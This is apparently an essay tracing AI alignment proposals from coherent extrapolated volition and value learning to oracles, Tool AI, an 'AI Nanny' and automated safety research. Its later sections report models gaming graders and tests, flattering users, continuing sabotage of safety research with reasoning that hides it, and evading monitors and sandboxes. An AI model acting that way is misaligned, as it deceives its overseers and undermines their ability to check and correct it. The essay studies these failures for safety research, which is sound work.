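Making an AI uncertain about its goals was not enough by itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose programmer tells it to love its mother and father. It decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. After a patch makes it aim for his satisfaction, it plans to rewire his brain. After another redesign, it gladly accepts his correction, but by then it has already transformed the American Midwest. Only the last version, which remembers having been wrong about its goals before, takes a few seconds to check before acting.

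The scheme also rests on circular reasoning, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. A young AI believes that its programmers know what Friendliness is because they have told it so. The circularity is harmless if they do know. But if the AI finds an independent reason to distrust them, their assurances cannot help, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same thing.

A further weakness is that the AI accepts correction only while it expects to learn from it. Once it is nearly certain what its programmers meant, it has almost no reason to listen, even if it became certain by misreading the evidence. The design therefore works best early on, when the AI knows little and can do little damage.

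### Coherent extrapolated volition

The 2001 design did not specify what the programmers' descriptions were supposed to describe. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should act on the wishes people would share under better conditions.

His starting point is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Handing over box A follows Fred's decision but does not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would want in this corrected sense, and "extrapolation" for the process of working it out from a detailed model of his mind. The proposal has several conditions:

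| Condition | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| If we knew more | Fred would ask for box B |
| If we thought faster | With another week to think, a person would replace an elaborate plan with a simple one |
| If we were more the people we wished we were | Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but he hopes to become someone who does not hate |
| If we had grown up farther together | People develop their values among others, so the AI should not model them as if each lived in a padded cell |
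| Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish | People may want the AI to ignore some of their desires, or to replace the whole method |

"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated wishes must agree, without strong opposition cancelling them. A wish counts for less if it contradicts the person's other wishes (which Yudkowsky called muddle), if the AI cannot predict it reliably (which he called spread), or if the person as they are now would find it hard to understand. He suggested that a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

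He gave no formula, but invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the AI considers giving everyone a perfect memory. Of every 100 people, 60 want this with a strength of 1, which the AI halves because their wishes are muddled. Another 10 oppose it with a strength of 4 and for settled reasons, and the other 30 have no view:

Support = 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30

Opposition = 10 × 4 = 40

The AI does not give people perfect memories, although supporters outnumber opponents by six to one. If there were only five opponents, support would outweigh opposition by 10, but the AI might still not act. Yudkowsky wanted it to need much more agreement to impose a particular future than to prevent one. If it needed a margin of 25 to impose a change and 5 to stop one, a margin of 10 would not be enough for it to give people perfect memories, but would be enough for it to stop somebody else from carrying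 out a plan that people opposed.

Within days of drafting these rules, Yudkowsky doubted whether the AI should start with them. If every change requires a compromise, people may never agree to remove a bad rule about compromise. He came to see the proposal as a way of asking humanity what it wanted, after which the system might replace itself or shut down. He would not write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten.

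Yudkowsky justified this restraint by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present values and to include everyone in the extrapolation, so he thought he should do the same. He also wanted the future to benefit from moral progress that people had not yet made. An AI that enforced the common opinions of 1800 would have kept practices that now horrify almost everyone.

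The programmers could stop the machine but not choose the outcome. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and only approve or reject it. Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three attempts with different definitions, since a team that tried sixteen would in effect be choosing the result.

He ranked this problem below the technical ones in the order of research. He thought that choosing something good for the AI to do was of middling difficulty, and that the hard part was giving it any stable goal that would not destroy humanity by accident. He also thought that people enjoyed arguing about the goal too much. On the mailing list where he and others discussed these ideas, people had to donate to the Singularity Institute before they could speculate about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be. The price was $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for the whole period until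 the singularity.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, had proposed a more direct method, which was to control what rewards the machine. He argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are always ambiguous, and worried about a machine that would look for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer. Under his proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned into more powerful machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

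He saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to care for each person as a mother does for each of her children. He also thought that it should have no self-interested values.

Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. In a passage quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, a superintelligence built on it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. He compared this with a story about an army neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

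Hibbard objected that he had never proposed the army's type of network, and that any superintelligence would recognise faces better than people do. He had also changed the design in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep learning what happiness is, with human agreement as its reward, while another would learn to produce happiness.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that the problem was general. While the machine is weak, it cannot make billions of tiny faces, so nobody has the chance to tell it that they do not count. Once it can make them, it is too powerful to correct. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

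In a second email, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished the ability to tell two things apart from the ability to categorise them correctly. Any capable machine can tell a smiley face from a smiling person, just as a computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. But the pictures alone don't determine whether the two belong in the same category. The machine has to learn that from its training examples, and many rules fit the same examples. If the training set contains smiles, dogs, cats, boats and cars, then "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" both classify all of it correctly, and they disagree only when smiley faces turn up later. A network the size of a planet would have the same problem if it had only the same examples.

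Hibbard (2006) replied that people rely on shared categories all the time, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn those categories too. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that a tiny drawing is not a human being. In a public summary, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

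Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about intelligence, because a machine can know the difference between a drawing and a face without its goals depending on that difference. But Hibbard was right that a machine can learn human categories if it has enough varied examples and continued correction. The 2004 design was weak because the machine could influence the people whose agreement and happiness rewarded it.

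Hibbard later identified this fault himself in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), where he conceded that the machine would gain by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about smiling faces but thought his admission made it moot.

Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, tried to remove the machine's incentive to alter people so that they rate their lives more highly. A first machine would only learn and report a model of the world, including each person's values. A second machine would act, and would use the modelled people's values to rate possible futures. These would be the values people held when the second machine started, even for futures in which they had been changed. Suppose, with invented scores, that in one future people are healthy and free and rate their lives 0.7, while in another the machine has altered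 them to rate any life 1. The old design, which uses the altered people's ratings, chooses the second future. If people's present selves would rate the altered life only 0.1, the new design chooses the first.

The paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2019) thought that similar ideas in *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, vindicated the design. The design's drawback is that it lets people's present values control a future in which they may have better ones. The machine could update its model as people change, but if it expects to do so, it again has some reason to influence the change.

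### A learner that is unsure of its own utility function

Hibbard credited Dewey, among others, with describing the general problem behind his error. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that a reinforcement learner, which is a machine built to maximise a reward signal, has a goal that does not match human goals. It tries to get the reward, and what people want done is only a means to this. Dewey's alternative begins with a pool of possible utility functions and treats what it sees and does as evidence about which one is right. It chooses the action *a* that maximises:

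Σ P(*h* | *a*) × Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes. The first sum covers all such histories, weighted by how likely each is if the agent takes action *a*. The second sum covers all candidate utility functions *U*, weighted by how well that history supports each one. This gives Yudkowsky's 2001 idea an exact form.

*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can take a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose that one candidate function gives 1 point for a delivery to the home and the other gives 1 for a delivery to the workplace. The drone starts with weights of 60 and 40 per cent. It can also ask the customer, which costs 0.1 and produces the right answer 95 per cent of the time:

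| Action | If "home" is right | If "workplace" is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the home | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Fly to the workplace | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Ask, then fly there | 0.95 − 0.1 | 0.95 − 0.1 | 0.85 |

The drone asks. If the customer says "workplace", the weight of that function rises from 40 per cent to:

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 93%

The drone asks questions and accepts the answers because doing so helps it serve a goal it has yet to learn, so nobody had to program it to do either.

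The rule that turns evidence into weights is the weak part. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, showed that an agent's existing values may lead it to interfere with what it learns. Suppose that sandwiches arrive cold at the workplace, so a delivery there is worth only 0.5. If the drone could learn the truth without any loss, it would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But if it can phrase its question so that every customer says "home", and its rule accepts the answer as true, it expects 1, so it asks the leading question. A sound rule would not count a forced answer as evidence, so the drone would gain nothing by forcing one. Armstrong worked out when this problem arises for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

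Human values are hard to infer from behaviour. Someone who buys cigarettes may value smoking or may be failing to stop. Asking people does not settle what they value either. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) surveyed research on motivation and moral judgement and argued that human values are complex and hard to specify. Hibbard concluded from this that machines should learn values the way translation programs learn languages. Translation programs based on rules written by linguists had done poorly, while those that learned from large amounts of text did better.

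A learner also has to apply what it has learned to situations it has not been shown. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* lists open problems for systems that learn values from labelled examples, the issue on which Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values, which may help because people want many things as means to something else. Someone who values health and believes that a new treatment will restore it probably values the treatment, even if no example mentioned it.

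### Whose values, and do they agree?

Dewey's formula works for any set of candidate utility functions, so it leaves open whose values the machine should learn. Yudkowsky wanted to start with everyone alive and include chimpanzees only if those people's extrapolated wishes favoured it. He preferred this to giving each person a separate volition, because a group can later choose individual control, while separate individuals may have no way to change the rules between them. He was also unsure that an infant's volition, extrapolated alone, would include growing into a human adult.

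Yudkowsky's method could turn out badly for a minority. If 80 per cent of humanity remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He called this a real possibility and relied on the Last Judge to stop it. But a judge who rejects outcomes until one looks acceptable is choosing for humanity, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard said he was less afraid of a machine that fails to learn human values than of one that learns the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominates everyone else on their behalf. No method of learning values can prevent this, since the owners decide whose values the machine learns. Hibbard considered the political problems harder than the technical ones.

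Even with everyone included, there may be no consistent set of wishes to act on. Suppose Ann ranks three futures A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cat ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Weighting preferences by strength can break the circle, but only if the machine can compare that strength between people. Hibbard had no principled way to do this, so he had every modelled person rate futures from 0 to 1.

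Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, connects this problem with proofs in ethics that no rule for comparing whole populations can satisfy all of several principles most people find obvious. Eckersley concludes that a powerful AI should not have a single fixed utility function. The proofs are a good reason for the AI to remain uncertain, but it still has to act when the principles conflict.

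Yudkowsky hoped that people would disagree less after extrapolation, since some disagreements are really about facts. He imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents and need only find out which side is safer. The idea that reflection helps has some formal support. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under broad conditions an agent gains in expectation by pausing to refine its values before it acts. It also shows that when one party to a purely competitive game refines its values, both may be able to gain. But the theorem does not imply that different people's refined values will be the same, and disagreements about what matters most could become sharper as people think them through.

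Extrapolation may also lack a definite answer. A person's convictions may depend on which of two philosophers they read first, and either set of convictions would be what that person would think after learning more. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and thought that any good one would do. He also worried that a sufficiently accurate model of a person might itself be conscious. Excluding such models could make the predictions less accurate or bias them.

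In 2010, Goertzel proposed "coherent aggregated volition" to avoid most of this speculation. LessWrong's *Value Learning* lists it among the proposals for giving AI human values. The AI would start from people's actual goals and beliefs and look for a compact, consistent set that stays close to them and fits the available evidence. This is easier to define than what people might come to value, because researchers can ask people what they value now.

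Its disadvantage is that it includes the hatreds and prejudices that extrapolation was supposed to remove. Fred's hatred of Steve would count, and an aggregation carried out in 1800 would have included a good deal of support for slavery. Goertzel's use of evidence would correct such views where they depend on false beliefs. But the AI would then have to predict what people would value after learning the truth, which is a modest form of extrapolation.

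### What language models changed

Companies now train models mainly by a method closer to Hibbard's 2004 design than to anything the Singularity Institute proposed. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give a higher score to the answers they prefer. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

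Here *r* is the reward model's score. An answer that scores two points more than its rival should win about 88 per cent of comparisons. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. In a variant that Anthropic published in 2022, another model makes many of the comparisons using a written list of principles.

This training uses the judgements of people a company hires and the principles the company writes, rather than extrapolating anyone's volition. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came closer to Goertzel's alternative. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on those with broad support. But the company decided whom to ask and what to do with the result, so Hibbard's political worry still applies.

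The resulting models understand ordinary human values far better than early researchers expected of any machine that was not yet dangerous. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued, in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, that this should change people's minds. He said that MIRI's researchers had thought it very hard to write down, or otherwise obtain, a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had predicted a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

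Yudkowsky replied that putting human values into a machine's preferences is different from putting them into its model of the world, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Others pointed out that a judge that is reliable on everyday cases may fail once a powerful optimiser searches for the outcomes the judge rates highest. Among billions of strange possibilities, the top-rated one is likely to be one the judge has rated wrongly.

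The 2006 emails support part of each position. Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell smiling faces from drawings of them, so current models' ability to do this does not refute him. But he said that getting a machine to classify things as people do was a "humongous nontrivial challenge" that more intelligence would not solve. Training on a large part of all human writing has mostly solved it for familiar cases. His planet-sized network failed because it had only a few kinds of example, whereas language models have a vast number.

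Machines have become much better at estimating the weights that Dewey's formula places on possible utility functions. Barnett was right that this was once a large part of the problem. The improvement makes several old proposals more practical. For instance, a company can now use one model to judge another model's plans. But the formula also assumes that the agent chooses its actions by those weights, and present training does not guarantee this.

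### High scores and real help

Training rewards what graders approve of, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a model cannot do a task. It can admit this and score 0.3, or it can fake a result and score 1 if the graders are fooled and 0 if they are not. If they catch 80 per cent of fakes, faking scores 0.2 on average and training favours honesty. If the work gets harder to check and they catch only 60 per cent, faking scores 0.4. With these invented scores, the model learns to fake results whenever graders catch fewer than 70 per cent of fakes.

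Companies have already seen mild and more deliberate versions of this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In June 2025 METR reported that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster, in some runs it found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned it as its own work. When asked afterwards whether the user wanted this, the model answered no. This is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction, because the model could identify the user's goal but pursued the score.

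These cases also count against the most pessimistic version of the early worry. Gaming a test falls far short of trying to take power, and the models were useful for most tasks. Developers found the faults, and OpenAI could withdraw its update.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, has put a substantial probability on an AI takeover. One of his concerns is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. The incentive grows as models take on work that people cannot easily check. A better understanding of human values does not remove this incentive, since a model that can accurately predict what its graders hope to see can also fake it more convincingly.

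## Could a limited machine buy time or do the remaining research?

Nobody has shown how to make a very capable machine pursue what people want instead of what its graders reward. Several people therefore proposed first building a machine more limited than a free-acting superintelligence. It might be safe with a simpler goal, and people could use it to solve the remaining problems or to hold back more dangerous machines in the meantime.

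### A machine that only answers questions

An Oracle AI is a general AI that only answers questions. It seems to require much less theory than a Friendly AI, because its designers have to give it an aim such as accuracy rather than everything people value, and people still decide what to do with the answers. Most versions also limit the machine's contact with the outside world. This confinement may buy time with early systems but probably would not contain a true superintelligence.

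Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making general AI safe, explain why this simpler aim can still go wrong. An oracle whose goal is accuracy can use more computing power, so it may slant its answers now to obtain hardware that will improve later ones. If its goal is to answer as many questions as possible, it may manipulate people into asking easy ones. Even "take no actions" is hard to define, because people act on the oracle's answers.

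Forecasts illustrate the problem. Suppose an oracle scores a point for each correct prediction, and someone asks whether a bank will survive the month. If the oracle says yes, it has a 90 per cent chance of being right, but if it says no, depositors panic and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time, so it says no. Stuart Armstrong later suggested scoring only answers that a random process discards before anyone reads them. In those cases the bank fails 10 per cent of the time, so the oracle scores better by saying yes. This removes the incentive to cause the event, but it works only for questions that people can check without using the answer.

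Owners would also want to let the machine act. Trading programs place orders within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an American military plan in which people would supervise machines that select lethal actions on their own, instead of approving each action. People can also give up control without changing the machine. Doctors may come to trust a program's treatment advice and start to follow it automatically, and officials can avoid blame by doing whatever a program recommends.

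### Karnofsky's Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed a machine with no goal of its own, modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on their taking its advice, so it has no incentive to deceive them.

He described a tool as a program with two steps:

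1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data.
2. Show the user that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives.

An agent takes the same first step but then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, and that general AI would therefore probably arrive as a tool, as most software had. He distinguished such a tool from the oracles the Institute discussed, which had goals and which people hoped to contain.

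Supporters of the Institute had told Karnofsky that a general AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent by doing so. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and stop, leaving a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend how to collect them. He accepted that some people might launch an agent to gain power, but thought that anyone so reckless would ignore a theory of Friendliness. He therefore saw better security as the remedy. He also expected a tool to help so much with designing a Friendly AI that it would make all earlier theory irrelevant.

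Later that year, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded simple only because it was described in English. To give good advice on any subject, the machine would have to work out what the user wants, model the world, search for plans and explain them, and nobody knew how to build a machine that could do any of these things. It also could not check every possible action, so its advice would depend on how it searched. In Yudkowsky's example, Rubik's Cube, mathematicians found a position that needs at least 20 moves, but it took another 15 years to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that does better than people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

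It is also difficult to get useful explanations from the tool. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which no person can read. If designers reward the tool for explanations that lead users to good outcomes, it may give a false explanation that persuades them to accept the plan it rates highest. If they reward it for making users predict the outcome correctly, it may choose plans that are easy to predict over plans that are good. Yudkowsky concluded that building a tool needs largely the same specialists as building a Friendly AI, though they would have one less part of the work to do if the machine did not modify itself.

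This is a strong reply to the claim that a tool needs no safety theory, but a weaker one to the claim that tools are safer. If a person has to read a bad plan and carry it out, there are more chances to notice the mistake than if the machine carries it out itself.

### What became of the forecast

Karnofsky's forecast looked accurate at first. GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT wrote text and left users to decide what to do with it. They could discuss almost any subject, and they did not improve themselves while they worked. Yudkowsky had thought it unlikely, though possible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle without self-improvement. Today's models already outperform experts at many tasks without rewriting themselves while they run.

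Companies then turned the tools into agents with a fairly short program that runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next command. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2012 that most software already acts without human approval, because approval is usually too slow or adds too little. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval. A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same progression at work. Once a script answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible.

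The time needed for approval explains much of the change. If an agent takes 400 steps to finish a day's programming and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes and use up a large part of the time saved. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would also be more capable, since a system that can choose what to look up or compute next learns and reasons better than one that cannot.

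The other part of the forecast, that people would be able to see how the machine reached its advice, has proved less accurate. A neural network has no separate list of actions and scores for a programmer to display. When a user asks it to explain an answer, it produces more text, which may or may not describe how it reached that answer.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed another alternative to a single agent with its own long-term goals. Superhuman ability could come from many AI services, each with a limited task. Companies use models this way, with separate copies writing, testing and reviewing code. But the copies often come from the same general model, so a fault in one is likely to be in all.

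### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An oracle or a tool does nothing about careless developers elsewhere. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would stop them, and published a journal article on the idea the following year. The machine would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include:

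- preventing technologies that threaten its ability to do its job;
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- not changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence;
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel disliked the idea but thought the alternatives were worse. He believed that nobody could halt technology, that it was letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that governments were too slow to keep up. He also thought people had no idea how to build a Friendly superintelligence, and that a Nanny would give them time to find out. He chose the 200-year term more or less arbitrarily, and people could restart the Nanny if they had not solved the problem by then.

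Goertzel thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI because it would hardly modify itself. Its designers would not have to keep its goals stable through radical self-improvement, or predict the behaviour of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. They would need a slightly superhuman AI with explicit goals, which he thought possible within a couple of decades if people tried hard enough. He expected designs like his own OpenCog to accept such goals easily, and a close copy of the brain to be much harder to control.

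Muehlhauser and Salamon suspected that a safe Nanny would require every solution that a Friendly AI requires. Goertzel's list of goals for the Nanny gives this suspicion considerable support. The machine has to work out what most people would oppose if they were better informed. This means extrapolating their wishes, a modest form of coherent extrapolated volition. Before handing over control, it has to judge whether a more intelligent successor is safe, the problem that Löb's theorem makes difficult. It also has to distinguish safe research from unsafe research, because it must prevent dangerous AI while people spend two centuries studying how to build a better one.

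Goertzel admitted that nobody could state the goals precisely. He therefore wanted the Nanny to stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood them, although it might misunderstand this instruction too. He imagined somebody finding a fatal flaw just after the launch, and answered only "Oops." He was less convincing about Omohundro's drives. He thought they applied mainly to AIs competing with equals, but Omohundro's chess-playing robot would want more computers even without competitors.

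The Nanny would also be hard to design because it would have to work safely for so long. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of going irreversibly wrong, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting 200 years safely. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a yearly risk of about one in 20,000. Goertzel could reply that a world without a Nanny may be far more dangerous. If that world faced a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, it would have only about a 13 per cent chance of surviving 200 years. All of these rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, on which the case for a Nanny depends.

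### How Sotala and Yampolskiy ranked the options

Sotala, then at MIRI, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared these ideas with many others. They judged some promising for the medium term and others for the long term, when people would need to guarantee that machines that act freely are safe.

| Proposal | Sotala and Yampolskiy's judgement |
|---|---|
| Oracle AI | Medium-term shortlist; a useful stepping stone, but easy to turn into an agent |
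| Confinement | Medium-term shortlist; a first line of defence |
| Goals that make an AI easier to control | Medium-term shortlist; worth studying, but not enough alone |
| Regulation and human enhancement | Medium-term shortlist; could reduce the risk somewhat |
| Learning human values | Long-term shortlist; the most reliable approach if it can work |
| Human-like designs | Long-term shortlist; less reliable but possibly easier |
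| Formal proof | An important aid to any design |
| AI Nanny | On neither shortlist; promising, but perhaps unworkable |
| Giving up the technology | Not viable |

The ranking is the judgement of two researchers, who offered it as a starting point for further work. They treated Tool AI as a kind of Oracle AI, so it has no rank of its own. The medium-term AI designs could help a cautious team but would not stop anyone else from building an unsafe machine. A Nanny would stop them, but only if its makers could specify its goals, which might be as hard to define as those of a free-acting AI. The researchers doubted oracles because they expected competition to push owners towards letting the machine act, and those doubts have held up well.

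### Which problems can people leave to a machine?

If a limited machine can do research, people need to finish only the work it cannot safely do for them. Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* asks which problems biological humans have to solve, and which a successful Friendly AI could solve by itself or with the help of uploaded humans. Yudkowsky had already left the machine to work out the content of human values. *AI the Problem with Solutions* suggests that if nobody settles the theory of value before AI arrives, people may instead need a theory of how a machine should act while the question is open.

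Researchers can leave a problem to a machine only if the machine is trustworthy before the problem is solved. They could leave much of moral philosophy to a machine that accepts correction, but they would first have to work out how to make it accept correction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that some work should also be postponed because a discovery is valuable mostly for giving people the knowledge sooner than they would otherwise have it. If more capable minds will soon be able to answer the deepest questions of science and philosophy, today's researchers gain little by answering them a few years earlier. He advised them to focus on making it more likely that such minds will exist and be safe.

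AI companies took the idea further by planning to automate safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline for solving the main technical problems. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had argued that a research assistant needs far less ability than a superintelligence, and that people can judge a research proposal more easily than they can produce one. The team lasted less than a year, but other developers adopted the approach.

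In mathematics, checking an answer is often easier than finding it, since a proof may take years to find and hours to check. It is less clear that this holds for whether a new AI will stay safe once it is powerful, because researchers disagree about this and cannot run the decisive test in advance.

### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what people can postpone even if someone does build an aligned superintelligence. They reject the view that alignment decides everything, with the machine either taking over or solving all remaining problems. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and argue that some decisions will not wait for its help. Their test comes down to three questions:

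| Question | Cases in which people should start now |
|---|---|
| Will the problem arrive before a superintelligence that can help with it? | People use weaker AI to seize a country; AI damages public debate |
| Will the chance to solve it disappear first? | Norms for autonomous weapons; new institutions; choosing responsible leaders |
| Could early work bring help sooner, improve it or change who gets it? | Training data for useful tools; rules for AI's character; letting officials use AI |

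If the answer to all three is no, people can wait. An extra year of searching for new drugs by hand matters little if AI will soon do it much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because they expect it late in the explosion. They still want at least some people to develop expertise. By contrast, in 2000 Yudkowsky based his entire schedule on nanotechnology arriving first.

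The strongest case for acting early is that people can make some agreements to share power only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*. A guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 to it, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2, so it should accept the guarantee. Once it has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it, so it has no selfish reason to sign, and even a superintelligence could not bring back the earlier uncertainty.

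The same questions can help sort the early advocates' priorities. Training researchers and building institutions take years, so that work cannot wait. Much of the work on the theory of value can be left until later, provided that the first machines leave people free to change their minds. But the questions are of little use for alignment itself, because they assume that trustworthy help eventually arrives, while safety researchers have to use systems whose trustworthiness is still in question.

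### AI systems that do safety research

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem that stands in for humans supervising a more intelligent machine. Each copy had a workspace for running code, and the copies shared findings through a forum. In the problem, a weak model (the teacher) labels examples, and a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels. Researchers then measure how much of its ability the student shows despite the teacher's errors. If the teacher scores 60 and the student would score 80 with perfect labels, a student that reaches 70 has recovered 50 per cent of the gap.

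Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 per cent. The nine copies recovered 97 per cent after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. Their best method recovered 94 per cent on new mathematics problems but only 47 per cent on code. Anthropic also tried the method in the training of a much larger model and found no statistically significant improvement.

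The copies also tried to game the measurement. In the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student give that answer. People were able to catch this because the problem had a clear purpose and a score they understood. The experiment is good evidence that AI can search for solutions to a well-defined safety problem faster than people can. But Anthropic chose the problem because it had a clear score, and many of the hardest questions in safety do not have one.

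Checking may therefore hold safety research back more than capability research. If people have to do a quarter of safety research at their own speed and AI makes the rest 20 times faster, safety research as a whole becomes about 3.5 times faster. If only a twentieth of capability research needs people, the same AI makes it about ten times faster. Safety research would then fall further behind, even though AI had sped up both.

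A model that does safety research might also sabotage it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined this by giving four Claude models research tasks like those they would do inside an AI company. None started to sabotage the work unprompted. The Institute then placed them partway through tasks in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, and in most of those its reasoning did not match its actions. The other three models continued it in 0 to 4 per cent of cases. The test conditions were artificial, so these rates do not show how often the models would sabotage real work.

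Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice such behaviour, and it is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models can now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When told to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The Institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

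This matters most for research that nobody can score. People can test a faster training method proposed by a model by running it and measuring the result. But they have to trust a model's finding that its successor is safe to release, or repeat much of the investigation themselves. Karnofsky expected a tool to explain how it reached such a conclusion, but people are less and less able to check the explanations current models give.

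## How should the research be organised, and how could a race be avoided?

AI systems can now do some safety research, but people still have to decide who does the rest, who sees the results, and how to stop competitors from skimping on safety. Some early advocates wanted a small private team, while others preferred a public software project, university research or government control. Their choice depended largely on how many people would have to cooperate for a plan to work.

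### How many people have to cooperate?

Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing the risk by the amount of cooperation they need:

- **Unanimous strategies**, such as giving up a technology altogether, fail if anyone refuses to cooperate.
- **Majoritarian strategies** work if most people cooperate. For example, a law might make researchers publish how they intend to keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage.
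- **Local strategies** need only a few people in one place, such as a team that builds the first Friendly AI.

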